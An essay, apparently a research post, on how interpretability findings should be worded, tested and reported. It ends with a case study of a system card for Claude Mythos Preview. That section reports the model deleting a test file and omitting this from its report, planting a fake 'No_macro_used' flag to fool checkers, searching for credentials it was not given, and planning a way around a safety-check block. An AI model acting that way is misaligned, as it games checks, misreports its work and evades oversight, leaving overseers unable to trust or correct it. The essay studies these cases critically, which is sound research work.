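| A test on lies and honest mistakes | "The feature fired on the false reply. In our test set, it fired on 90 of 100 lies and 30 of 100 honest mistakes, a likelihood ratio of 3." |
| Suppression of the feature in 500 similar conversations | "Suppressing the feature lowered the rate of false stock claims from 20 to 12 per cent. Suppressing 20 control features by the same amount lowered it by 1 point on average." |
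| A rerun of this conversation with the same random seed | "With the feature suppressed, the model gave this customer the correct answer. It repeated the false answer when we suppressed each of the 20 control features instead." |

If the researcher has only the feature's label, the firing is a lead to follow up. With the test results, it is weak support on ENFSI's scale for a lie over a mistake. If half of such false replies are lies, the firing raises the probability of a lie from 50 to 75 per cent. If only 1 in 20 is a lie, it raises the probability from 5 to 14 per cent. Comparing lies with true statements, 2 in 100 of which make the feature fire, would have given a ratio of 45 instead of 3, but that comparison is irrelevant because the reply is already known to be false.

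Suppressing the feature across many conversations justifies saying that it affects how often the model makes false stock claims, but doesn't establish why this customer received one. The rerun of this customer's conversation justifies saying that the model would have answered correctly with the feature suppressed. The smallest possible p-value with 20 controls is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the researcher shouldn't state this too strongly either.

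All four results together still don't justify "knowingly lied". A feature for eager sales talk could produce every one of them, if such talk is more common in lies than in mistakes and leads the model to promise lamps it doesn't have. The researcher would need to test the feature on honest sales talk to check the label. They would also need evidence that the model had picked up the correct stock figure before it answered. Anthropic's attribution graph for the maths problem provided such evidence by indicating that Claude Opus 4.6 had already computed 491.

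### "May" and "suggests"

A more cautious researcher might have written, "The feature fires on lies, but we haven't tested whether it affects the model's replies," which tells readers what remains open. "This feature may represent deception" is just as cautious, but it is compatible with a likelihood ratio of 1, 3 or 80, and no experiment could prove it wrong. Readers also can't tell whether the doubt is about the label, whether the feature misfired on this reply, or whether the model uses the feature at all.

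Joshi and colleagues ignored hedges when they assigned rungs, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". They wanted to measure what someone skimming an abstract could take away. Ignoring hedges may be unfair to careful writers, but it made little difference to the results, since the coder noted an explicit hedge for only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap.

"Suggests" is similarly vague in "The activations suggest that the model recognised the test." It is more informative to replace the word with counts for tests and for an alternative: "The feature fired on 60 of 100 tests and on 15 of 100 equally formal requests from real users." The feature fired four times as often on tests, so its firing favours a test over a formal request by that factor.

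Hedges are still useful when nobody has measured anything, because deleting "may" would turn a guess into an assertion. "May" can also mark a hypothesis honestly if the writer names an alternative and a test that would distinguish the two: "This feature may represent deception, or only an accusing tone. Testing it on honest accusations would show which." An experiment could count against this claim even though it contains no number. A number without an alternative is less helpful. Readers of "May represent deception (AUROC 0.95)" can't tell whether the honest examples were geography facts or court reports about fraud.

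Careful wording needs figures to support it. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) examined ten public leaderboards that rank AI models by average score. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the higher-ranked model had a negligible lead, won on too few of the tasks, or would lose its lead if a few datasets were removed. Oh recommends writing "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "state of the art", but warns that readers may come to take the new phrase to mean the same thing unless win rates and effect sizes accompany it. "Is decodable from" could likewise come to mean "encodes" if papers use it without reporting the probe's score and the control's.

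## What a report should disclose

Readers need more than a probe's score and its control to judge a finding. Several groups of researchers have proposed what else an interpretability paper should disclose.

### Four proposals

Joshi and colleagues attach a one-page checklist to their study of wording. Authors use it to state what they measured, the rung of their method and the rung of their claim, and to check that the claim's rung isn't higher than the method's. If it is, they either add an experiment or use a weaker verb. They then list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the finding applies, such as "GPT-2 small, English subject-verb agreement". But authors could complete all seven items without reporting a probe's score or a control.

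*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* emphasizes statistics more. In its recommended workflow, authors first state their target: the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured success. They then report how much error their chosen explanation leaves, because even the best explanation they considered may be poor. If three circuits fit the evidence equally well, they should report all three. They also report the uncertainty, comparisons with null models, and the scope of the claim. Authors can still pick a target that favours their explanation, but readers will be able to see that choice.

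Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, concentrate on causal claims. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from an experiment. For example, someone who patches a component and concludes that the behaviour normally runs through it assumes that the patch didn't activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu want authors to:

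1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or an association;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

If reports had to disclose their assumptions, "Interpretability in the Wild" would have had to state that it assumes its GPT-2 circuit for naming the recipient of a gift contains every pathway for the task, that patching activates no other pathways, and that its score captures the behaviour.

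In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a public platform rather than a fixed list. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments, partial results and criticisms there, and use this evidence to debate and revise guidelines. Lan and colleagues motivate the proposal with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them incomparable. The platform would also track the assumptions behind each claim and warn people following the claim if an assumption turns out to be false. The proposal depends on researchers taking part, and Lan and colleagues have not yet tested whether they will.

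Under all the proposals, authors should match a claim to its method and admit which alternatives remain. The proposals differ most over who should set the rules. Lin and Liu want conferences to add their requirements to submission checklists, while Lan and colleagues want guidelines to develop through use, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Of the three fixed lists, only the dead salmons workflow requires null models. None of the three has a separate item for how many candidates the researchers searched or for expected signs that failed to appear, though both matter when a match is partial or weak.

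### An audit of ten papers

To show that authors rarely disclose their assumptions, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler causal model) and probing. One person coded each paper on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Result |
|---|---|
| Claim in the abstract | 2 made an explicit causal claim without naming its basis, 8 implied one, and none named a basis |
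| Assumptions in the main text | 6 discussed some, 4 stated none, and none had a dedicated section |
| Tests that could count against the claim | 3 had only a sensitivity analysis, and 7 had nothing |
| Validation score used in place of assumptions | 5 did this, 3 did it with caveats, and 2 kept the two apart |

The last dimension covers scores, such as how well a circuit reproduces a behaviour. A circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly without being the one the model uses, so reporting the score doesn't replace stating the assumptions. The two papers that distinguished the score from the assumptions were both written to criticise such scores.

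The lack of dedicated sections is unsurprising, because nobody had asked authors to write one. It matters more that four papers stated no assumptions anywhere. Lin and Liu acknowledge that their counts don't estimate a rate for the field, because they chose the papers deliberately.

Two other people then coded 30 papers, and Lin and Liu report that none had a dedicated section. But these coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found one in the main text. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed only 57 per cent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, since clear statements would have been easy to code, but the disagreement could equally come from a vague coding rule or from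 reading only abstracts. The smaller audit is useful as a set of ten worked examples, and the 30-paper audit adds little to it.

### A short form for partial and weak matches

The form below combines these proposals and adds items for the problems that partial and weak matches raise. It isn't an established standard, and nobody has tested whether it helps readers.

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | Readers can compare it with the evidence, and others can quote it without strengthening it |
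| How the researchers found the feature, and how many candidates they searched | The best of thousands of features can look impressive by luck |
| What they predicted beforehand | A prediction can fail, whereas an explanation chosen afterwards always fits |
| Expected signs that were missing | A list of successes makes a partial match look complete |
| The control result | Readers can see how much of the score a simpler explanation accounts for |
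| Alternatives still open | Other researchers learn what to test next |
| Scope | The result may not hold for other models, dictionaries or texts |

Suppose a team looks for a feature that stands for flattery in a chatbot, meaning praise the user hasn't earned. All the details here are invented. The team might fill in the form like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Feature 8214 fires more often on flattery than on deserved praise. We don't claim that it represents flattery or that the model uses it. |
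| Search | We searched 32,768 features at three firing thresholds, using 400 replies. An earlier search for a feature that fires when the model agrees with a user's mistake found nothing. |
| Predictions | On new replies, the feature would fire on at least 70 of 100 flattering ones and at most 20 of 100 with deserved praise. Suppressing it would lower the rate of flattery by at least 5 points more than suppressing control features. |
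| Missing signs | The feature fired on 31 of the 100 replies with deserved praise. Suppressing it lowered the rate of flattery by 3 points, against an average of 2 for 20 control features. |
| Control | The feature fired on 74 of the 100 flattering replies. A list of twelve praise words flagged 68 of them, and 35 of the 100 with deserved praise. |
| Alternatives | The feature may respond to all praise, or only to certain words. |
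| Scope | One model, one SAE, and English replies to people who asked for feedback on their writing. |

A paper that reported only the 74 hits would make the feature look like a good flattery detector. With deserved praise as the alternative, the feature's likelihood ratio is 2.4 and the word list's is 1.9, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 100 replies of each kind. A reader can quickly work out from the form that the match is both partial and weak. If the team hadn't run the suppression test, it could write "not tested", which would still be useful.

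### Exploratory and confirmatory work

The team's search through 32,768 features was exploratory. The team was looking for a hypothesis, so it could change the threshold or the label as often as it liked. The test on new replies was confirmatory, because the team had already fixed the feature, threshold, label and what would count as success.

To preregister a study, researchers record these decisions in a dated document before they see the data. They then run the test once on held-out data, which nobody used in the search, and report the outcome of every prediction. The flattery team's first prediction was correct, and the other two were wrong.

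The team might now rename the feature "praise", which would explain why it fires on both kinds of reply. But the new label is exploratory because the team chose it after seeing the results. To confirm it, the team would need a new prediction and new replies, perhaps including praise for a third person and sarcastic praise.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, give a good example of how to report partial or weak matches. They studied a small language model that learned to follow a girl's name with "she" and then lost this rule later in the same training run. They committed their predictions and thresholds to version control before reading the data, then marked each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. One prediction missed its threshold by 0.008, and they marked it as failed. In another experiment, they edited the training text to weaken the rule. It disappeared in all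 three runs, as predicted, but in two of them the edit also damaged unrelated abilities, so they marked the result as unscoreable. They also kept a separate set of random seeds for a blind replication.

Their predictions also show why the direction matters. They expected stronger edits to do more damage, and the results for four levels of editing came out in that order. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 24. It would have been 1 in 12 if they had also counted the opposite order as a discovery.

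Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the test items that a public website uses to score labels for SAE features. The strongest firing in these items is usually on the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and only checks whether the middle token is marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. However, Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880 when their positions in the negative examples were drawn at random.

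Chen then tested whether this shortcut changes which features rank highest. By the preregistered criterion, the test did not show that it does. Chen also ran the test on artificial rankings to see how large an effect it could detect. It first detected the shortcut at a weight of 0.6 in the scores, so it could have missed a smaller effect. An appendix lists the changes to the plan and the analyses that weren't in it. Readers need the plan to check all this, and the preprint describes the preregistration file as still "to be released".

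Experiments on models often cost so little that a researcher can try dozens of versions and register only the one that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore has a template section on pilot tests, where researchers disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they used, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. In interpretability, the equivalent disclosure is how many layers, thresholds and dictionaries the researchers tried. A registration date can't prove that nobody ran the test beforehand, so it is safer to collect or generate the test data after registration.

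Preregistration doesn't improve a badly designed test. If the flattery team had used recipes as negative examples, the feature would probably have passed the test, but the team would have learned little about flattery.

### Selected examples, failed searches and abstracts

Selected examples do no harm if readers know how the authors selected them. Anthropic's researchers called their published attribution graphs a biased sample and estimated how often the method worked. Lan and colleagues recommend evaluating a method on random samples or the full data, and reporting the negative cases. For the flattery feature, the team could print five clear examples and add 20 random ones in an appendix.

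Failed searches are harder to see. Suppose 20 teams look for a feature that doesn't exist, and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding a false match. The chance that at least one team finds one is 64 per cent. If only teams that find a match publish, readers see the false match and none of the failed searches. Lan and colleagues think researchers have little incentive to write up negative results, and want their platform to give public credit for doing so. A team that publishes a later result can mention its earlier failures in a sentence, as in the flattery form.

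Joshi and colleagues note that many papers use strong language in the abstract and leave the caveats for later. Their study of wording can't show how often this happens, because it scored "the circuit" the same whether or not a paper acknowledged in its discussion that other circuits might exist.

A caveat can be very short, so lack of space is a poor reason to omit one. Chen labels one comparison "post hoc" in the abstract and states that the features were "not shown to be reordered". The flattery team could write: "One of 32,768 features fired on 74 per cent of flattering replies and 31 per cent of replies with deserved praise. A list of praise words did nearly as well, and suppressing the feature had no clear effect."

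### Objections to reporting standards

Some researchers will object to the extra computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many checks, such as shuffling labels, need no retraining, and that researchers can estimate uncertainty from activations they have already stored. The objection still applies to null comparisons that require training new SAEs. But disclosing that nobody ran a check takes almost no effort. The main risk is to the author's reputation, if reviewers punish a paper for admitting a gap that other papers hide.

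Another objection is that the field is too young for standards. Lan and colleagues answer that early drafts of standards would reveal where researchers disagree, and that general methods such as patching and steering are likely to last. They also want to keep requirements minimal. The objection applies more strongly to fixed pass marks, such as a minimum F1 score, than to disclosure. If researchers later discover that a control matters, they can more easily reassess papers that listed their controls.

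Required statements could also turn into boilerplate. Lin and Liu want reviewers to tell substantive statements from perfunctory ones, but they also supply templates for authors to copy, which may make the problem worse. Items that require numbers should be harder to fill with boilerplate, because authors can't copy the number of candidates they searched or the result of their control from another paper.

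Standards might discourage exploration if reviewers treat every blank item as a fault. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist isn't meant to do this, and the dead salmons paper exempts exploratory work. An exploratory study with "none" under predictions can still be worth publishing. Reviewers may not accept that, and a separate category for exploratory papers might help.

The pragmatic objection is that explanations don't need to be true if they are useful. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this to Nanda and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed judging interpretability by its success on measurable tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail on the ultimate goal.

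The pragmatists are right about performance claims. If a probe catches 73 per cent of harmful actions at a 1 per cent false positive rate, its operator may not care what the probe represents. But the operator still needs to know which test set produced those figures and whether a simpler tool would do as well. Chen's result shows how a benchmark can mislead without a comparison to a simpler tool.

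### The cost of understating a warning

These proposals mostly aim to prevent overstatement, but understating a finding causes problems too. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its new model deliberately weakens some of the code it writes. Shortly before release, a researcher finds that a feature related to sabotage fires on the model's code, with a likelihood ratio of 3. This raises the probability to only 2.9 per cent, so sabotage is still very unlikely.

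A thorough check costs $10,000 and would certainly find the problem, while releasing a model with the problem would cost $500,000. The researcher's finding raises the expected loss that the check would prevent from $5,000, which is less than the check's price, to about $14,700. The developer should therefore pay for the check even though the warning is probably false. If the researcher withholds the finding as too weak to mention, the developer won't know that the check is worthwhile.

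Weak signs can also add up. Four independent signs of this strength, each found by a different team, would raise the probability from 1 to 45 per cent, but nobody can combine them if the teams don't report their results.

A good argument for restraint is that staff who receive too many false alarms stop responding to them. At a probability of 2.9 per cent, the developer would run about 34 checks for every real problem. The developer can afford that at these prices, but could not if each check took a month or if the feature fired a thousand times a week. In those cases, the developer has to rank the warnings by probability and potential harm, which again requires researchers to state how strong each one is.

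A sentence like "the activations may be consistent with sabotage, although further work is needed" is hard to act on because it leaves out how strong the evidence is and what to do next. A researcher can be just as cautious about the evidence and still make a clear recommendation: "The feature fires on 30 per cent of deliberately weakened code and 10 per cent of ordinary bugs, so this is weak evidence of sabotage. We recommend a code audit before release because a missed case would do serious harm."

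## A published case: signs that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about its grader

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, contains an uncertain warning of this kind. Section 4.5 reports signs that the model thought about how a grader would judge its work and kept this out of its written reasoning. If it did, people who monitor training by reading a model's reasoning could miss the motive for some of its behaviour. The evidence comes from transcripts, an activation verbaliser and an SAE, which only partly agree.

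### The deleted test file

In one training episode, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test that had been passing. The model then deleted the file containing that test instead of repairing the fix. It reasoned that removing a file is different from modifying one and that this file was a redundant old version. It later reported that all five target tests passed, but left out the deletion. It never mentioned grading, although the prompt included a line saying that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass.

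Anthropic then ran the verbaliser on the episode. While the model was considering the deletion, one description included the phrase "grading prioritizes the new file". On the tokens just after the deletion, the descriptions mentioned worry about being penalised for deleting tests. In total, the verbaliser described thoughts about a grader on roughly 10 per cent of the tokens.

An SAE feature related to self-aware rule-breaking fired as the model deleted the file, but the researchers found no feature for grader awareness. They were still inclined to trust the verbaliser because it mentioned grading on so many tokens, and they suspected that their SAE was too small to have learned the feature. They described grader awareness of this kind as rare and said they had not tested whether it affected the model's output.

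### The transcript and the SAE features

The transcript alone shows that the model deleted a test despite the instruction not to modify test files, and that it left this out of its report. It doesn't show why, since the model's written justification may have been its real reason or an excuse.

The rule-breaking feature adds little evidence. Anthropic shows the texts on which the feature fires most strongly but doesn't report its precision or recall. The feature may also have been responding to the topic, since the model was writing about whether a deletion would break the rule.

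Even if the label is right, the feature may not have made the deletion more likely. In another episode, the model was searching a computer's memory for credentials it hadn't been given. When Anthropic amplified a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model searched less and often refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then used ordinary methods instead. A feature related to a forbidden action can therefore make that action less likely as well as more likely.

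The missing grader feature is mild evidence against the verbaliser's account. If there was an even chance that the dictionary contained such a feature, the earlier calculation gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. Anthropic's explanation for the gap is plausible and has a precedent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored it. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting the scoring system, which the verbaliser did describe.

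The researchers could have tested their explanation by running the SAE on texts that openly discuss a grader. If a feature had fired reliably on those texts, its failure to fire in the episode would have been much stronger evidence against the verbaliser. Anthropic had already identified features for evaluation awareness and reward hacking, which are closely related to grading, to monitor training. It would be useful to know whether those features fired in the episode.

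### A prompt that mentioned reward

A model that has just read about its reward very likely has some information about grading in its activations. Anthropic acknowledges that the model presumably knew it would be graded, so the claim that its activations contained such information needs little further support.

For the same reason, the verbaliser's mentions of grading are weak evidence for the more interesting claim that the model was reasoning about how to satisfy or avoid a grader. Verbalisers usually get the theme of a text right, and grading was part of this text, so the descriptions could have mentioned it whether the model was calculating its chances of being penalised or its activations only reflected the prompt.

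The figure of 10 per cent covers the whole episode. Separate counts for the tokens before and after the deletion would be more informative, because a worry that appeared only after the deletion can't have caused it, though it could have influenced the model's decision to leave the deletion out of its report.

Anthropic also describes an episode in which the model was told to avoid macros, Python and scripts but used macros anyway. It put an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. The verbaliser described this as a compliance marker intended for potential checkers. Anthropic mentions no line about reward in this prompt, which removes one source of doubt. But a person reading the script would probably also guess that the variable was there to fool a checker. The verbaliser may have inferred this in the same way, since it is also a capable language model, and Fraser-Taliente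 and colleagues acknowledge that it could draw inferences beyond what the activation contains.

### Ten per cent, compared with what?

To interpret the 10 per cent, readers need to know how often the verbaliser mentions grading in similar episodes without a grader. Anthropic doesn't give that rate. Its closest figure comes from a control for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model thinks it is being tested. The verbaliser's descriptions indicated such awareness on seven of about 2,700 model turns (0.3 per cent) in 465 transcripts of internal coding work. In simulated test scenarios, 7.6 per cent of turns showed awareness in either the descriptions or the model's own text.

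This control is good evidence that the verbaliser doesn't mention tests everywhere. But it concerns tests in general, not graders, and the researchers read only the activation just before each reply, not activations throughout an episode. They also caution that false signs of awareness could be more common in high-stakes conversations. In a similar control with Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 tokens per transcript and flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so their topic probably explains the mentions.

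A better control would use coding tasks with failing tests and no line about reward. The published episode would be unusual if the verbaliser produced text about a grader on 10 per cent of tokens in only 1 of 100 such episodes, but unremarkable if it did so in 30 of 100. The higher rate might occur because the verbaliser associates software tests with grading. The researchers should compare whole episodes, because tokens within an episode share a context and aren't independent observations.

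They should also state how many episodes they examined, because a search through many can turn up a striking one by chance.

### How often verbalisers invent content

Anthropic warns that the verbaliser can confabulate, but treats consistent mentions of a concept, especially across several tokens, as solid evidence that the activations represent it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that recurring claims are more likely to be true. A randomly invented detail would probably change from one token to the next, so random invention is a poor explanation for mentions of a grader throughout an episode.

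A systematic error could still recur. The researchers also tested only claims about the input text, which they could check, not claims about the model's thinking. They found false claims at a substantial rate, and that rate stayed roughly flat as training continued.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) later confirmed the problem in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, calling these inventions significant. In one of their examples, a text about a Korean language programme mentioned Cornell gift cards, but the verbaliser's description placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. For verbalisers of the small open model Qwen3-8B, rewarding accuracy briefly at the end of training substantially reduced false claims, but rewarding it throughout training made the descriptions vague. Their reward ignored claims about the model's inner state because the judge couldn't check them, so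 it's unclear whether the fix makes statements about a grader more reliable.

The training objective helps explain these errors. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation does.

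Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this distinction on one publicly released verbaliser. He used the reconstructor, the model that turns descriptions back into activations, to choose between descriptions. It picked the original description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the original edited to include one false claim, it picked the original only 60.2 per cent of the time in a sample of 35, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is consistent with chance. The test is small and treats the original description as true, although it may contain errors. Still, it is a reason to assess claims one at a time, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does, instead of trusting a statement about a grader because the whole description reconstructs well.

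Words such as "worry" need particular caution. In the procedure Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, verbalisers first learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to focus on what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbaliser may therefore describe ordinary information as a thought because it learned to write that way.

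None of these studies measures how often the Mythos Preview verbaliser mentions a grader when the model isn't thinking about one. Bazzani and Mossing show that a similar error rate can be measured. They gave Qwen3-8B tasks it couldn't complete and checked whether the verbaliser indicated that the model had made up an answer. On transcripts without a made-up answer, the verbaliser wrongly indicated one about 1 per cent of the time.

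### From a description to a cause

Even an accurate description wouldn't establish that thoughts about a grader led to the deletion. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could help identify when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and their changes to the method didn't help. They also cite a study in which verbalisers were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

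The simplest causal test would be to rerun the episode many times without the line about reward and count the deletions. The researchers could also suppress a direction related to grading just before the model decides. Elsewhere in section 4.5, Anthropic similarly cut off transcripts before a destructive action and had the model continue them under different interventions.

A later experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 bears more directly on the question about graders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the verbaliser's descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the edit into a steering vector, and applied it to one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random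 vector. Information about reward affected the answers in this toy task. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment also doesn't establish why Mythos Preview deleted a file.

### The steering experiment on evaluation awareness

Anthropic ran a causal test for evaluation awareness, using a method it had already applied to Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers built three vectors from pairs of prompts by subtracting the activations on one side of the pairs from those on the other. One vector contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, another contrasted situations with and without monitoring, and a third concerned agents that behave differently when observed. The researchers made several control vectors in the same way from neutral sentences, such as one about a train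 arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

They then suppressed each vector in an early version of Mythos Preview while other models ran it through simulated scenarios and scored its conduct. They used roughly the highest strength that didn't produce strange outputs. Suppressing the vectors made the model mention tests less often and raised its average misconduct score. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. The increases for deception were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The charts include 95 per cent confidence intervals.

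This experiment supports causal claims that the deleted test file doesn't:

| Claim | Deleted test file | Steering experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the activations changes behaviour | Not tested | Yes, modestly and on average |
| The change exceeds that from neutral vectors | Not tested | Yes, for at least one vector |
| The concept explains one particular action | Not tested | Not tested |

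Anthropic's account is inconsistent about how many vectors had an effect. Anthropic first states that suppressing all three led to moderate increases in misconduct, but later reports that some had smaller or nonsignificant effects. The controls, neutral sentences about trains, help rule out general disruption but can't separate suspicion of a test from broader caution. Control vectors about rules or harm that don't mention tests or monitoring would separate these better. The researchers also used an early version of the model and slightly different scenarios, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the final model.

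### How others retold the findings

Some of the overstatement began with Anthropic. It writes that the activations "reveal latent reasoning about being graded", but its own rule for the verbaliser supports only the weaker claim that the activations represent a concept. That claim would hold even if the activations only echoed the prompt and the model did no reasoning about a grader.

Other writers then dropped more of the caveats. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the policy institute IST, states as fact that the model "reasoned internally" about avoiding detection by a grader. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a blog post about the wider safety findings, is subtitled "Interpretability traces caught the model in the act." In a newsletter post, akulakov says the verbaliser "decodes" the model's internals and concludes from the macro episode that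 the model reasoned about deception and then carried it out. Anthropic had described the unused variable in that episode as an apparent attempt to fool automated checks, and had not tested whether thoughts about a grader influenced it.

In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Rathod used the phrase "direct observation of the model's internal state" about a different set of episodes, in which the model appeared to cover up misconduct. Features related to concealment and manipulation fired in some of those episodes. But researchers directly observe only numbers, and the feature labels and the verbaliser's descriptions are both interpretations of those numbers.

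Rathod's claim that the model was internally aware that its actions in these episodes were deceptive fits one of his examples especially badly. After a safety check blocked the model from adding a risky permission setting, the model planned a way around the block. The verbaliser described this workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention but not a belief that it was wrong. Rathod mentions that the severe incidents involved earlier versions, but his separate account of the grader finding omits the verbaliser's tendency to confabulate and the lack of a causal test.

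Retellings can also leave out what a percentage counts. Rathod reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts the model privately considered whether it was being tested, which matches Anthropic's count for separate conversations within an investigation. The share is over half for whole investigations, partly because some end with an open discussion of the test, and about 7 per cent for turns. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, states the unit and lists ambiguous turns separately.

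Failure-First, a project that studies how models fail, treats Anthropic's white-box findings as substantial corroboration of its own result that models often detect a safety problem and comply anyway. The findings come from different methods, but they corroborate that result only as far as the feature labels and the verbaliser's descriptions are correct. By contrast, *White-Box Interpretability* notes in a short summary that the verbaliser may confabulate and that Anthropic treats consistent mentions as solid evidence. This caveat takes only a few words, so others who left it out had room to include it.

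### Later system cards

The Claude Opus 4.7 card again includes white-box monitoring and refers to the Mythos Preview card for the approach. For Claude Opus 4.8, Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used verbalisers to find training cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. Such cases are stronger evidence than the deleted test file because the verbaliser can't simply have taken the topic from the prompt, though it may still have inferred a grader from the type of task.

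"Appeared to reason" is also more careful than "reveal", but this is Bazzani and Mossing's wording, and the card may use different words. Their short summary mentions neither a comparison rate nor a causal test, so it is weak evidence of any change in how Anthropic reports such findings.

### The finding in two sentences

A calibrated statement about the deleted test file would be: "In one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file, left this out of its report and never mentioned grading. An activation verbaliser, which can invent content, described thoughts about a grader on roughly 10 per cent of tokens, but an SAE showed no feature for grader awareness. The activations probably carried information about grading, since the prompt mentioned reward. Without a rate for comparable episodes or a causal test, we don't know whether the model reasoned about a grader or whether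 this affected its behaviour."
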